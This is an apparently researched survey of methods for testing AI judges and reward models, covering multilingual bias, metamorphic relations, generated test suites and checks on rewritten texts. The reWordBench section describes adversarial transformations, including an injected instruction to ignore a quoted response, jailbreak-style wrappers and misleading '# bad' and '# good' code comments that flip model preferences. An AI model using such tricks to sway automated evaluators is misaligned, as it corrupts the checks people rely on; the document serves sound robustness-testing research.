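*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on parallel questions and answers in 25 languages, with the rubric in English. It measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The paper gives the average as about 0.3, but the individual values in its results average 0.24 for correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

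These values sound alarming, but kappa is a poor measure for this test. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so every verdict should have been "correct". Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 97.67 percent of the answers. Two verdicts chosen at random with that acceptance rate would agree 95.4 percent of the time, so its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to an observed agreement of about 96.1 percent. GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.37, but accepted fewer answers, and its verdicts agreed only about 90.8 percent of the time. A perfect judge would accept everything, making both P and Pₑ equal to 1, and its kappa would be zero divided by zero.

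Kappa can therefore be low even when agreement is high, although some judges did badly on any measure. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, accepted only 79.03 percent of the answers on the same questions, and the same calculation gives an agreement of about 69 percent between languages.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used a more demanding test, with pairs of answers that had a known winner. GPT-4.1 mini translated the instruction and both answers of 419 English items into Chinese, and also produced versions that mixed the two languages, under instructions to preserve every error. Four judges had flip rates of 10.7 to 14.4 percent compared with English, and all four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy as a judge, for example, fell from 78.8 percent in English to 72.8 percent in Chinese, with ties counted as half correct.

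The translations may have caused some of these flips. Yin's automatic audit flagged 19 items for problems such as lost text or changed numbers, and without them the flip rates were still 9.1 to 13.8 percent. But such an audit would not detect a translation that fixed the worse answer. Some tasks also don't translate well. One item was a quiz on English vocabulary, which may become a different task in Chinese.

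Yin also translated only the answers, and had judges compare correct English answers with their Chinese translations. The expected verdict was a tie, which is right when judging accuracy but not when judging whether the answer follows the user's language. The judges returned ties in 82.3 to 97.5 percent of these comparisons and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often than the English one.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English in most judges, using a different design. Their judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They measured the preference as accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus accuracy when it was in the other language. A judge that was right 85 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second would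 have a 15-point preference for English. Since only one answer was correct, such a preference causes errors, unlike a preference between two equally good translations.

The language of the question also affected some judges' choices. When the question was not in English, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favored English answers, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favored answers in the question's language. The judges were supposed to find the correct answer. M-Prometheus 14B's preference would be sensible if it were instead checking whether a reply used the user's language.

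When both answers were in the same language, the accuracy gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. This may be because judges have less knowledge of the cultures behind other languages, but some questions may also have lost their original meaning in translation. Fluency in a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its culture, and the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) recommends treating the two as separate abilities.

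The direction of the bias also varies when judges score one answer at a time. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which languages with less training data received lower scores, while *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports the opposite. Judges in that paper were asked for "an absolute quality score from 1 to 5" without any named criterion, so it's unclear whether they were allowed to count fluency or cultural fit.

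Human labels would help settle such conflicts, but they are often missing where testers need them most. The 2026 survey of multilingual judging examined 33 papers and found that 23 had compared a judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper presented a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English.

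### Edits that change meaning between languages

*BabelJudge* avoids translation by damaging existing texts in each language, so the judge should always prefer the undamaged version. It tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B and found an accuracy of 83.5 percent in Hindi, 81.5 in English, 77.0 in Arabic and 66.0 in Swahili. Its composite reliability score, which also penalizes inconsistency and bias, was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The difference is 0.164, or 23 percent of the Hindi score, though the paper calls it a 23-point gap. Each language had only ten reference texts, so differences between the texts may explain some of the gap.

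The comparison also assumes that the same edit does the same damage in every language. *BabelJudge* describes its edits as language-agnostic because they work on sentence endings, digits and words separated by spaces. One edit removes capitalized or otherwise name-like words. In the English kettle reply, the only capitalized word is "You", and the sentence still makes sense without it. The German version has five capitalized words, and without them it no longer mentions the kettle, the days or the receipt. Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so an edit that relied on capitals alone would leave the text unchanged. The correct verdict would then be a tie, but the test would still count only a preference for the original as correct.

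All four languages that *BabelJudge* tested put spaces between words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai generally don't, so a program that splits text at spaces could treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word and delete the sentence when it tries to remove a word. Edits that drop or shuffle sentences can also go wrong. Chinese uses a different full stop from English, and Thai often uses a space instead, so a program that looks only for English punctuation may find a single sentence and have nothing to shuffle. A program that searches for the digits in "30" will also miss the Chinese characters for thirty.

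A tester could adapt these edits to other languages with a word splitter, a list of sentence endings and a name detector for each language. The tester would still need to check that the edits damage the text about equally in each language before comparing a judge's scores across them.

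## How to state a relation for a judge

A correct score can depend on the criterion, the text and even the country the user lives in, so a tester has to write all of this down before running a test. But Segura, Durán and colleagues report in *A Template–Based Approach to Describing Metamorphic Relations* that many of the 119 papers in an earlier survey omitted key information about their relations or assumed that readers knew it.

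An omission or other mistake in a relation can spoil every test that depends on it, and testers reuse relations. Terragni and his colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models with only 36 relations, an average of more than 15,000 tests per relation.

Segura and colleagues propose a template that names the domain, defines the terms, lists any constraints and then gives the relation in the form "if ... then ...". They define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the program, meaning that a correct program always satisfies it. If a correct judge could break a proposed relation, it is not a metamorphic relation for that judge, even if most judges satisfy it.

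They wrote the template for ordinary programs, whose inputs a tester can often transform exactly. A relation for a judge also needs a criterion and a way to check each rewritten text. It has six parts:

- the criterion, including its score levels
- what changes: the rubric, the rest of the instruction, the question, the response, or the question and response together
- the texts to which the relation applies
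- the transformation
- the expected relation between the scores, with a tolerance
- the check that each case has to pass

### What changes, and in which texts

If a tester changes "30 days" to "90 days" in the kettle reply, a judge of factual accuracy should lower the score. But if the tester also makes that change in the policy given to the judge, the reply and the policy still agree, and the score should stay the same. The edit to the reply is identical in both tests, so describing it is not enough to determine the expected score.

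Ribeiro and colleagues tested this distinction on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, but replacing it in only one means they are no longer duplicates. BERT, an early language model, failed 11.8 percent of the tests that changed both questions and 35.1 percent of those that changed one. A tester who expected the same answer in every case would have counted correct changes of answer as failures and most of the real failures as passes.

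The relation also has to exclude texts for which the expectation is false. For example, Segura and colleagues describe a test of Google search in which reversing the order of the search terms should give similar results. The test applies only to searches that return between 1 and 20 results, because search engines may leave out some results of larger searches to save time. Likewise, if the relation is that shuffling sentences lowers a coherence score, it should exclude lists of unrelated tips.

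The Google example uses the program's own output to decide which cases to test, which can be useful for judges too. Making a reply worse can't lower its score if the score is already the minimum, so the tester may want to use only replies that the judge scores above the minimum. But a judge that wrongly gave every reply the minimum would then never be tested. The tester should therefore report how many replies this rule excluded.

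### How much difference to allow

A judge's scores can vary between calls even when nothing changes, so an invariance relation needs a tolerance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores when the judge scores the same text repeatedly, which measures how widely they scatter. If the tester averages n calls for each of the two texts, and the calls vary independently and equally for both, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is

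$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With σ = 0.4 and five calls per text, the standard error of the difference between the two mean scores is about 0.25 points. A tolerance of 0.5 is twice that, so a judge that treats both texts alike will exceed it by chance in roughly 5 percent of tests. With more calls, the tester could use a narrower tolerance.

The tolerance should cover only this instability. If the transformation itself may lower the text's score, the tester should change the expected relation instead of widening the tolerance.

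For a directional relation, the tester must decide whether the judge may leave the score unchanged. When Ribeiro and colleagues added a negative phrase to a tweet, they counted a failure only if the predicted sentiment became more positive by more than 0.1. This threshold tolerates small random changes, but a model that ignores the phrase also passes unless the relation requires a minimum change.

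### Two relations for the same list

The earlier bulleted version of the kettle reply could mislead a hasty reader into thinking that either 30 days or a receipt was enough. The following version avoids this by keeping the word "and":

> You can return the kettle if:
> - you bring it back within 30 days, and
> - you have the receipt.

Suppose the shop wants short replies written in full sentences, and its professionalism rubric takes one point off for a list. The tester can then use the same reformatting for two relations.

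| Part | Relation for factual accuracy | Relation for professionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Agreement with the returns policy, scored 1 to 5 | Writing as the shop's style guide requires, scored 1 to 5, with one point off for a list in a short reply |
| What changes | Only the reply | Only the reply |
| Texts | One-sentence English replies with two conditions that the customer must meet | The same replies, if the judge's average score for the original is at least 2 |
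| Transformation | Give each condition its own bullet and join the bullets with "and" | The same |
| Expected relation | The average scores over five calls differ by no more than 0.5 | The average score over five calls falls by at least 0.5 |
| Check for each case | Someone who knows the policy confirms that both versions state the same conditions and require both | Someone who knows the style guide confirms that only the list makes the new version less professional |

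The rubric takes off a full point, but the relation for professionalism requires a drop of only 0.5 points because the observed drop may be smaller by chance. With the same instability as before, a judge whose scores truly drop by one point would fail this test only about 2 percent of the time.

Suppose a judge gives the original an average of 4.8 and the list an average of 4.6 under both criteria. The difference of 0.2 satisfies the relation for accuracy but violates the one for professionalism. This judge may be ignoring layout, and a tester who used only the invariance relation would not notice.

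If a different shop preferred lists, the tester would reverse the direction of the relation for professionalism. If the shop had no view on lists, the tester would have no relation for professionalism to test until the shop formed a view. The relation for accuracy would stay the same in either case.

### Deriving relations for each judge

Writing such relations by hand for every criterion takes time, so Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE to have a language model do it. SANE starts from six general requirements. One is monotonicity, which for a toxicity judge means that adding toxic language should not lower the toxicity score. The model receives the judge's criterion, the code that runs the judge and some sample texts. It then lists the abilities the judge needs, such as recognizing an insult without swear words. For each ability, it writes recipes that each combine a transformation with an expected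 relation, and it uses them to produce test cases.

Ludwick and Hsiao ran SANE separately for judges of faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They used 1,200 examples from four collections for studying summaries, covering news, media interviews and council meetings. Claude Opus 5 wrote 133 recipes for the five judges.

A generated test is valid only if it meets three conditions:

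- The recipe's relation fits the criterion. A recipe that expects a list to leave professionalism unchanged does not fit the shop's rubric.
- The new text realizes the requested change. If the recipe asks for a false claim and the model adds a true one, the text does not.
- The relation applies to this particular text. A recipe that shuffles sentences to lower coherence may suit the judge, and the model may shuffle them as requested, but the relation still doesn't apply if the text is a list of unrelated tips.

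If A, Z and I stand for these three conditions, in the same order, and J means that a case meets all three, then

$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The experiment used ten cases for each recipe that fitted its criterion and compared SANE with the fixed list of tests in *Judge Reliability Harness*.

| Probability | SANE | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
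| The relation fits the criterion | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| The text realizes the change, given that the relation fits | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| The relation applies to the text, given both of the above | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| The case meets all three conditions | 0.568 | 0.606 |

The relation fitted the criterion in 108 of SANE's 133 recipes and in 25 of the fixed list's 35 pairings of a recipe with a judge, so tailoring the recipes helped. However, more than a quarter of the texts written for suitable SANE recipes did not make the requested change. The fixed list's texts failed less often, probably because paraphrasing a text is easier than writing, say, a contemptuous remark without swear words. Overall, a slightly smaller share of potential cases was valid for SANE than for the fixed list.

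The figure of 0.987 covers only texts that Claude Opus 5 had prepared for a particular recipe and that had already passed the other two checks. It doesn't show that a relation will apply to 98.7 percent of texts chosen at random, or that a tester can skip the last condition. GPT-5.2 alone decided both whether a text realized the change and whether the relation applied to it, so it may have missed related errors in both decisions.

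SANE's main advantage was the number of different tests. Ludwick and Hsiao kept a recipe if at least six of its ten cases were valid, which left 77 recipes for SANE and 21 pairings for the fixed list. Of these, 31 of SANE's recipes and 10 of the fixed list's pairings exposed a fault in a judge. SANE exposed faults in all five judges, while the fixed list exposed none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. But when all ten cases had to be valid, 8 of SANE's recipes and 7 of the fixed list's pairings exposed a fault.

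These fault counts may be too high, because a recipe counted after a single violation and each judge scored each text only once. If random variation makes a sound judge violate a relation in 5 percent of cases, the chance of at least one violation in ten valid cases is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The share of cases that violate a relation would be a better measure than the number of recipes with any violation.

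### Do tailored tests rank judges better?

Ludwick and Hsiao also checked whether models that pass more of the tests are better judges of faithfulness. They ranked 11 models by how well each separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a collection of human-labeled summaries. They also ranked the models by how many of the generated tests each passed. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the FaithBench ranking was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the fixed list.

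The fixed list's figure was only 0.100 because its valid tests discriminated weakly between the judges. Models of very different quality had similarly high pass rates, whereas the range of pass rates was 2.87 times as wide with SANE's tests. The list's ten unsuitable pairings did not affect the figure, because only cases that met all three conditions counted toward these rankings.

The number of tests may explain part of the gap. The rankings used 165 valid cases from SANE and 55 from the fixed list. If a judge passes 90 percent of 55 tests, the standard error of that pass rate is about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for 165 tests. When the models' pass rates are close, errors of 4 points can easily change their order. With only 11 models, a measured correlation of 0.100 does not rule out a moderate true one. The experiment covered only faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether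 tailored tests would rank judges of professionalism equally well.

Claude Opus 5 generated the tests in both suites and GPT-5.2 validated them, but no human checked them. Neither model was among the 11 that Ludwick and Hsiao ranked, so no judge took tests that it had written or approved. But if both models misunderstand a criterion in the same way, they can write and approve a faulty test that a good judge will fail. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotation would give an independent estimate of these errors. The close match with FaithBench is some evidence that such errors were not serious for the faithfulness criterion.

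### When a shared change cancels out

The relation for professionalism was possible only because the shop had decided how much a list should lower the score. Oddities such as stray quotation marks usually have no such rule, so Wu and colleagues compare rankings in *reWordBench*. They put ten quotation marks on each side of the question and each response, and require only that the better response still rank higher.

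Let a be the better response and b the worse one, with correct scores q(a) and q(b). Let d_a and d_b be the changes that the transformation should make to those scores, which are negative if it makes a response worse. The correct gap afterward is

$$q(a') - q(b') = [q(a) - q(b)] + (d_a - d_b)$$

If the change affects both responses equally, d_a equals d_b, so the change cancels out and the gap stays the same.

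Equal effects are sufficient but not necessary. The better response stays ahead as long as

$$d_b - d_a < q(a) - q(b)$$

In other words, the worse response must not gain on the better one by as much as the original gap.

Applying the same edit to both responses doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a shop scores how tidy its replies look. A two-word reply deserves 4.5 and a long one deserves 4.0. Twenty stray quotation marks dominate the short reply and cost it a full point, while the long reply loses only 0.2 points:

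| Reply | Correct score before | Effect of the marks | Correct score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Long | 4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |

A good judge should now prefer the long reply. A tester who required the original order would count this as an error and would pass a judge that still preferred the short reply.

The limits of the scale can have a similar effect. Suppose the better reply deserves a 2 and the worse one a 1, the lowest score. If a change should lower each score by a point, the better reply falls to 1 and the worse one stays at 1, so the correct verdict becomes a tie. To avoid both problems, the tester can choose pairs of replies that are similar in length, clearly different in quality, and scored away from the ends of the scale.

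A ranking relation also can't detect a judge that overreacts to both responses equally. If the quotation marks deserve a 0.2-point deduction but the judge takes 3 points off each response, the responses stay in the same order. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations barely affected the rankings but changed the scores drastically. They warn that this could make training unstable when a reward model supplies the training signal. They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which made its rankings more robust.

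### What the 28 transformations did

*reWordBench* applies 28 transformations to pairs from an existing benchmark, which records the better response in each pair:

- Nine use fixed templates. For example, one adds the quotation marks, another appends "and true is true" several times, and a third encodes the question in a simple cipher.
- Ten imitate noise that a judge might meet in use, such as typos, missing words, automatic paraphrases and errors from speech recognition.
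- Nine target particular kinds of task. Five edit code or mathematical answers, and four wrap a harmful request in a prompt that people use to get around a model's safety training.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models from late 2024. Seven assign each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and choose one. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model preferred the better response. The starting accuracies differ because the transformations apply to different tasks.

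| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| One word deleted from the question and each response | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| Better response quoted before the question, with an instruction to ignore it | 88.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 89.3% | 79.1% |
| Code minified | 91.1% | 86.2% |
| Each program appended to the other | 91.1% | 42.6% |
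| "# bad" added to both programs | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| "# bad" added to the better program, "# good" to the worse | 91.1% | 31.8% |

An unchanged accuracy does not mean that a model kept the same rankings. Let r be the share of pairs that go from right to wrong after a transformation, and w the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = r - w \qquad \text{flip rate} = r + w$$

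If the quotation marks changed 5 percent of a model's rankings from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right, 10 percent of its rankings would flip but its accuracy would stay the same. Because opposite flips cancel, the flip rate is always at least as large as the change in accuracy. When both programs contained "# bad", QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70 to 91 percent. It must have changed its ranking in at least 21 percent of the pairs, so it often violated the ranking relation even though its accuracy improved.

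Among the seven models that assign scores, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. If the relations behind these tests are sound, someone who uses the original benchmark to choose a reward model may choose poorly for messier texts.

### Are the ranking relations sound?

A reward model usually scores responses without a written rubric, so a tester has to infer the criterion from the benchmark. The natural criterion is correctness for mathematics and code, and something closer to overall quality for general questions. The criterion affects how much the tester can conclude from a drop in accuracy. The following three transformations show different problems.

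#### Deleting a word

This transformation deletes one random word from the question and one from each response. One example in *reWordBench* uses the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better response is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one names three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins) instead of two.

In the published example, the program deleted "live" from the question, "and" from the better response and "ocean" from the worse one. After these deletions, still only the shorter answer named exactly two animals. But if the program had deleted "shark" from the better response and "whales" from the worse one, only the longer answer would have named two, and a good judge should have reversed its preference. Deleting "two" from the question could also make the longer answer better, because the question would no longer limit the number of animals.

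Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations may not preserve meaning exactly. They required the original and edited texts to have a similarity of at least 0.7, as measured by a sentence-comparison model. But overall similarity is a poor check here, because a text can stay on the same subject while losing the one word that made it correct. A tester could keep numbers, negations and the words that answer the question unchanged, or use only responses in which no single word is decisive.

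Average accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points after the deletions. If the deletions changed the correct ranking of even a few pairs, those pairs could account for a noticeable part of such a small drop, so the drop is weak evidence of a fault in the models.

#### Swapping the answer formats

In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect response puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore do well by preferring boxes, without checking any mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats to test for this.

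Each response receives a different edit, so the argument about equal effects doesn't apply. If the criterion is mathematical correctness, the relation still holds, because neither edit changes the answer and so neither should change the correct score. In one example, the question asks for an angle of a triangle. The answer of 76 degrees is right and 90 degrees is wrong, whether or not the answer is in a box.

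The relation could fail if the question told the model to box its answer so that software could find it. After the swap, the correct response would break the instruction and the incorrect one would follow it, so a judge of instruction following would be right to reverse its preference. The question about the triangle has no such instruction, so this objection does not apply.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped the most, from 95 to 73 percent, so at least 22 percent of its rankings depended on the format. The effect varied considerably between models, and InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy rose by a point. Correct responses tended to lose points without the box and incorrect ones tended to gain points with it, as a preference for boxes would predict.

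#### Calling good code bad

The harshest code test adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. As before, the two programs receive different edits, and the relation holds for a judge of correctness because Python ignores these comments when it runs a program, so neither edit affects what the program does.

The relation is less certain to hold under other criteria. If a criterion covers documentation, both programs deserve a lower score, because one has comments that criticize working code and the other has comments that praise faulty code. These deductions may not be equal, so the correct ranking could change if the rubric gives documentation a large weight and the programs were otherwise close.

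The reward models usually had better evidence in the code than in the comments, since they had ranked 91 percent of these pairs correctly on average when there were no comments. A programmer who couldn't tell which of two programs worked might reasonably trust a colleague's note that one of them was bad, but the models could usually rank the programs correctly without one. After the comments were added, eight of the ten models chose the better program less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96 to 10 percent.

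When every line of both programs was marked "# bad", average accuracy fell by only 2 points, compared with 59 points when the comments differed. If the models simply had trouble reading code with a comment on every line, the two drops should have been about the same. Most of the models must have been following the words "good" and "bad", even when the code contradicted them.

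## Checking that the changed text still deserves the same score

A test based on a sound relation can still be bad if the rewrite changes something it was meant to preserve. Suppose a model rewrites the kettle reply in a casual tone and drops the receipt condition. A judge of factual accuracy should then lower the score, but a tester who expected equal scores would wrongly record a fault in the judge.

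Cho and colleagues found many such false alarms when they checked violations by hand. They report in their results section that 62 percent of the violations were real faults, and Terragni repeats that figure. Their introduction gives a figure of about 60 percent, but it puts the abbreviation for "false positive" after the words "true positive", so it is unclear whether that figure refers to real faults or false alarms. The paper gives the number of violations as 937 in one place and 967 in another. The sample had up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62 percent is an average across relations, not the share of all violations that were real. The three authors divided the violations among themselves and don't report how often two of them would have agreed.

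Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a language model told to add a misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" changed "capital" to "apitpul". Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for the text it was applied to.

Rerunning a test doesn't expose a faulty rewrite. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests nine more times. Of the false alarms that came from faulty rewrites, 46 percent recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. This makes sense because a model that correctly detects a change in meaning will detect it every time. A tester who keeps only the violations that recur in every run would remove some random errors but keep many of the bad rewrites.

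Even a small share of faulty rewrites can cause many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty. If a judge wrongly changes its score for 5 percent of the 950 sound pairs and rightly changes it for 60 percent of the faulty ones, the tester sees about 48 real judge errors and 30 false alarms. About 38 percent of the apparent errors are then false alarms, the same share as in the hand check.

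### Same meaning or same score?

Cho and colleagues give two examples of replacing a word with a synonym. Changing "What's the tallest building?" to "What's the highest building?" does not affect the correct answer. Changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may raise the correct sentiment score, although most people would say the sentences mean much the same.

A check that looks only at the two texts gives one answer for each pair, but the casual kettle reply deserves the same score as the original for accuracy and a different score for professionalism. The check therefore also has to consider the criterion. The tester should ask "Does this rubric give any reason to score these differently?" rather than "Do these mean the same?"

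Testers mostly use four kinds of check, and each can let a different sort of bad pair through.

| Check | How it works | A bad pair that it may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Construction by rule | A program makes only one kind of edit | Random typos that change "30 days" to "3 days", for an accuracy judge |
| Embedding similarity | A program measures how similar the two texts are overall | "30 days" changed to "90 days", for an accuracy judge |
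| Model validator | A language model answers a question about both texts | The casual reply, for a professionalism judge, if the question covers only meaning |
| Human annotators | People answer a question about both texts | The same casual reply, if the question covers only meaning |

### Rules and similarity scores

A rule is most trustworthy when someone can prove what it preserves. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service that applies 68 kinds of edit in 11 families. One edit reorders the alternatives in a JSON schema, which specifies the data a program accepts, and the reordered schema accepts exactly the same data. Other edits have no such guarantee. One swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there", and another replaces list numbers with dashes, which makes a later reference to "step 3" harder to follow.

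Tran measured how well the edits preserve meaning by using Llama 3.3 70B to check whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same.

| Edits | Share of pairs with the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting, such as extra spaces or a code block | 1.00 |
| Equivalent conventions, such as curly or straight quotation marks | 1.00 |
| Stray quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text | 1.00 |
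| Word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms | 0.74 |
| Average for all edits intended to preserve meaning | 0.67 |
| Average for edits intended to change the content | 0.15 |

These rates are rough because the pairs came from only six original texts and a single model judged them. Some of the low scores also reflect edits that Tran expected the model to reject, such as putting an emotional sentence before a question. The model's approvals can be doubtful too. For example, it accepted a change from "What is the capital of France" to a sentence that begins "Why did the capital of France" (the published table cuts off the rest).

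Even a perfect rate shows only that an edit preserved the meaning, not that the edited reply deserves the same score. Putting the kettle reply in a code block keeps every word, but a customer would wonder why the shop had sent her code. The edits with a rate of 1.00 are mostly changes in presentation, which a judge of professionalism may need to notice.

Embedding similarity is cheaper than asking a language model. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things usually get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

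$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A tester can compare the original and changed texts by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The tester keeps pairs of texts whose similarity is above a threshold, such as the 0.7 that Wu and colleagues used in *reWordBench*.

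No similarity threshold suits every criterion, because the similarity between two texts is the same whichever criterion the judge is applying. Even for accuracy alone, changing "30 days" to "90 days" alters one character and may barely affect the similarity, while a faithful rewrite in a casual tone changes most of the words. Raising the threshold could then reject the faithful rewrite before the text with the wrong number.

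Cho and colleagues had a related problem when they used similarity to compare outputs instead of inputs. They chose thresholds that kept 75 percent of the real faults in preliminary data, treating outputs as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. In question answering, 31 percent of the false alarms occurred because the measure did not score "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. Comparing a judge's numeric scores avoids this problem, but it remains when comparing a rewritten text with the original.

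Tran found a correlation of 0.57 between embedding similarity and the language model's verdicts, and concluded that embedding similarity would add little as a second check. *perturber* instead reports edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. This helps show that the model was not merely approving near-identical texts. Edit distance doesn't measure whether a change matters, as the one-character change in "90 days" illustrates.

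### Asking a model or a person

A model validator can check a condition specific to the task. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. One of its edits replaces part of the collection with noise. Replacing 5 percent is meant to leave the answer unchanged, unlike replacing 95 percent, but even a small amount of noise could remove the one fact the answer depends on. A model validator therefore checks whether the evidence needed for the answer survives, and its verdict overrides the original label of whether the edit was meant to preserve the answer.

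When testing a judge, the equivalent is to give the validator the rubric, the question and both texts. Ludwick and Hsiao similarly check whether the finished text contains the requested change and whether a relation applies to it.

A validator can be useful without being a good enough judge to do the scoring itself, because checking whether two texts deserve the same score is an easier job. The validator sees both texts and is told what the rewrite was supposed to change, so a missing receipt condition is easier to spot than it would be for a judge that sees only the rewritten reply. This helps less when it is unclear what the criterion covers, since comparing the two replies won't show, for example, whether the shop minds slang.

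People have long served as a stricter check. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) collected edited texts that make language models give wrong answers and filtered them, partly by using human annotators. Its filter rate compares an attack's success rate before and after this filtering:

$$\text{filter rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate after filtering}}{\text{success rate before filtering}}$$

If filtering cut an attack's apparent successes from 80 percent of texts to 8 percent, its filter rate would be 90 percent. Most attacks had a rate above 85 percent. *Adversarial GLUE* concluded that strong attacks tend to produce invalid texts, whose meaning has changed or is so ambiguous that annotators disagree.

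That does not mean that 85 percent of the texts had changed their meaning. The filtering removed around 60 to 80 percent of the examples for low transferability (they did not reliably fool other models), and a text that fools only one model can still be valid. But the result illustrates a danger in searching for edits that change a model's answer, which is that the search also finds edits that change the correct answer, since a good model then changes its answer too.

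### Do polished peer reviews deserve the same scores?

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) applied an invariance relation to AI judges of scientific peer reviews. Reviewers increasingly use language models to polish their writing, and a conference that scores reviews automatically would not want to reward polish alone.

Amirshahi and colleagues used 674 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences, and 4,044 rewrites of those reviews by language models, an average of six per review. The rewrites were meant to keep each reviewer's judgments, arguments and recommendations. GPT-5 mini scored the reviews on 29 metrics from four earlier systems, ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer. Each metric is a criterion with its own scoring prompt. The researchers left out metrics that explicitly assess style, such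 as clarity and readability, so they recognized that rewriting can matter for some criteria.

#### Two tests and a margin

For each pair, they subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's score. They then asked whether rewriting shifted the scores systematically and whether any shift was small enough to ignore.

To look for a shift, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign. Suppose five differences are −1, +2, +3, +4 and +5. Their ranks are 1 to 5, so the ranks of the positive differences add up to 14, and the negative difference has rank 1. If rewriting had no systematic effect, the positive and negative totals should be about equal. With many pairs, a large imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, so the metric counts as sensitive.

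A metric that doesn't show a shift is not necessarily stable, because the data may be too noisy to reveal one. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore also used an equivalence test called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One part tests whether the average shift is below an upper limit, δ, and the other whether it is above −δ. A metric has to pass both to count as robust. They set the limit at

$$\delta = 0.2\,\sigma$$

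where σ is the standard deviation of the differences for that metric. Because they tested 29 metrics, they also required a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, in each test.

Twenty-three metrics were sensitive and not robust, and the other six were robust and not sensitive. The table shows some of them.

| Metric | Scale | Average shift | Limit δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.383 | 0.061 | Sensitive |
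| Constructiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.311 | 0.060 | Sensitive |
| Relevance alignment (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.012 | 0.012 | Sensitive |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.058 | 0.030 | Sensitive |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.192 | 0.156 | Sensitive |
| Total insights (ReviewEval) | Count | −0.356 | 0.915 | Robust |
| Actionability score (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.012 | Robust |

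The limit is wider for metrics whose differences vary more. If two metrics both shift by 0.05 points and their differences have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, their limits are 0.02 and 0.1, so only the noisier one can pass. With enough pairs, a judge that assigned scores at random would also pass, because its average shift would be close to zero.

Relevance alignment has the opposite problem. Its shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale is too small to matter for most purposes, but it fails because its scores vary little, which makes the limit narrow. An earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover* counted it among seven robust metrics. The average shift was the same in that draft, but the standard deviation was 0.129, compared with 0.060 in the final version. The final version averages RottenReviews scores across each paper's reviews, which probably explains the smaller standard deviation.

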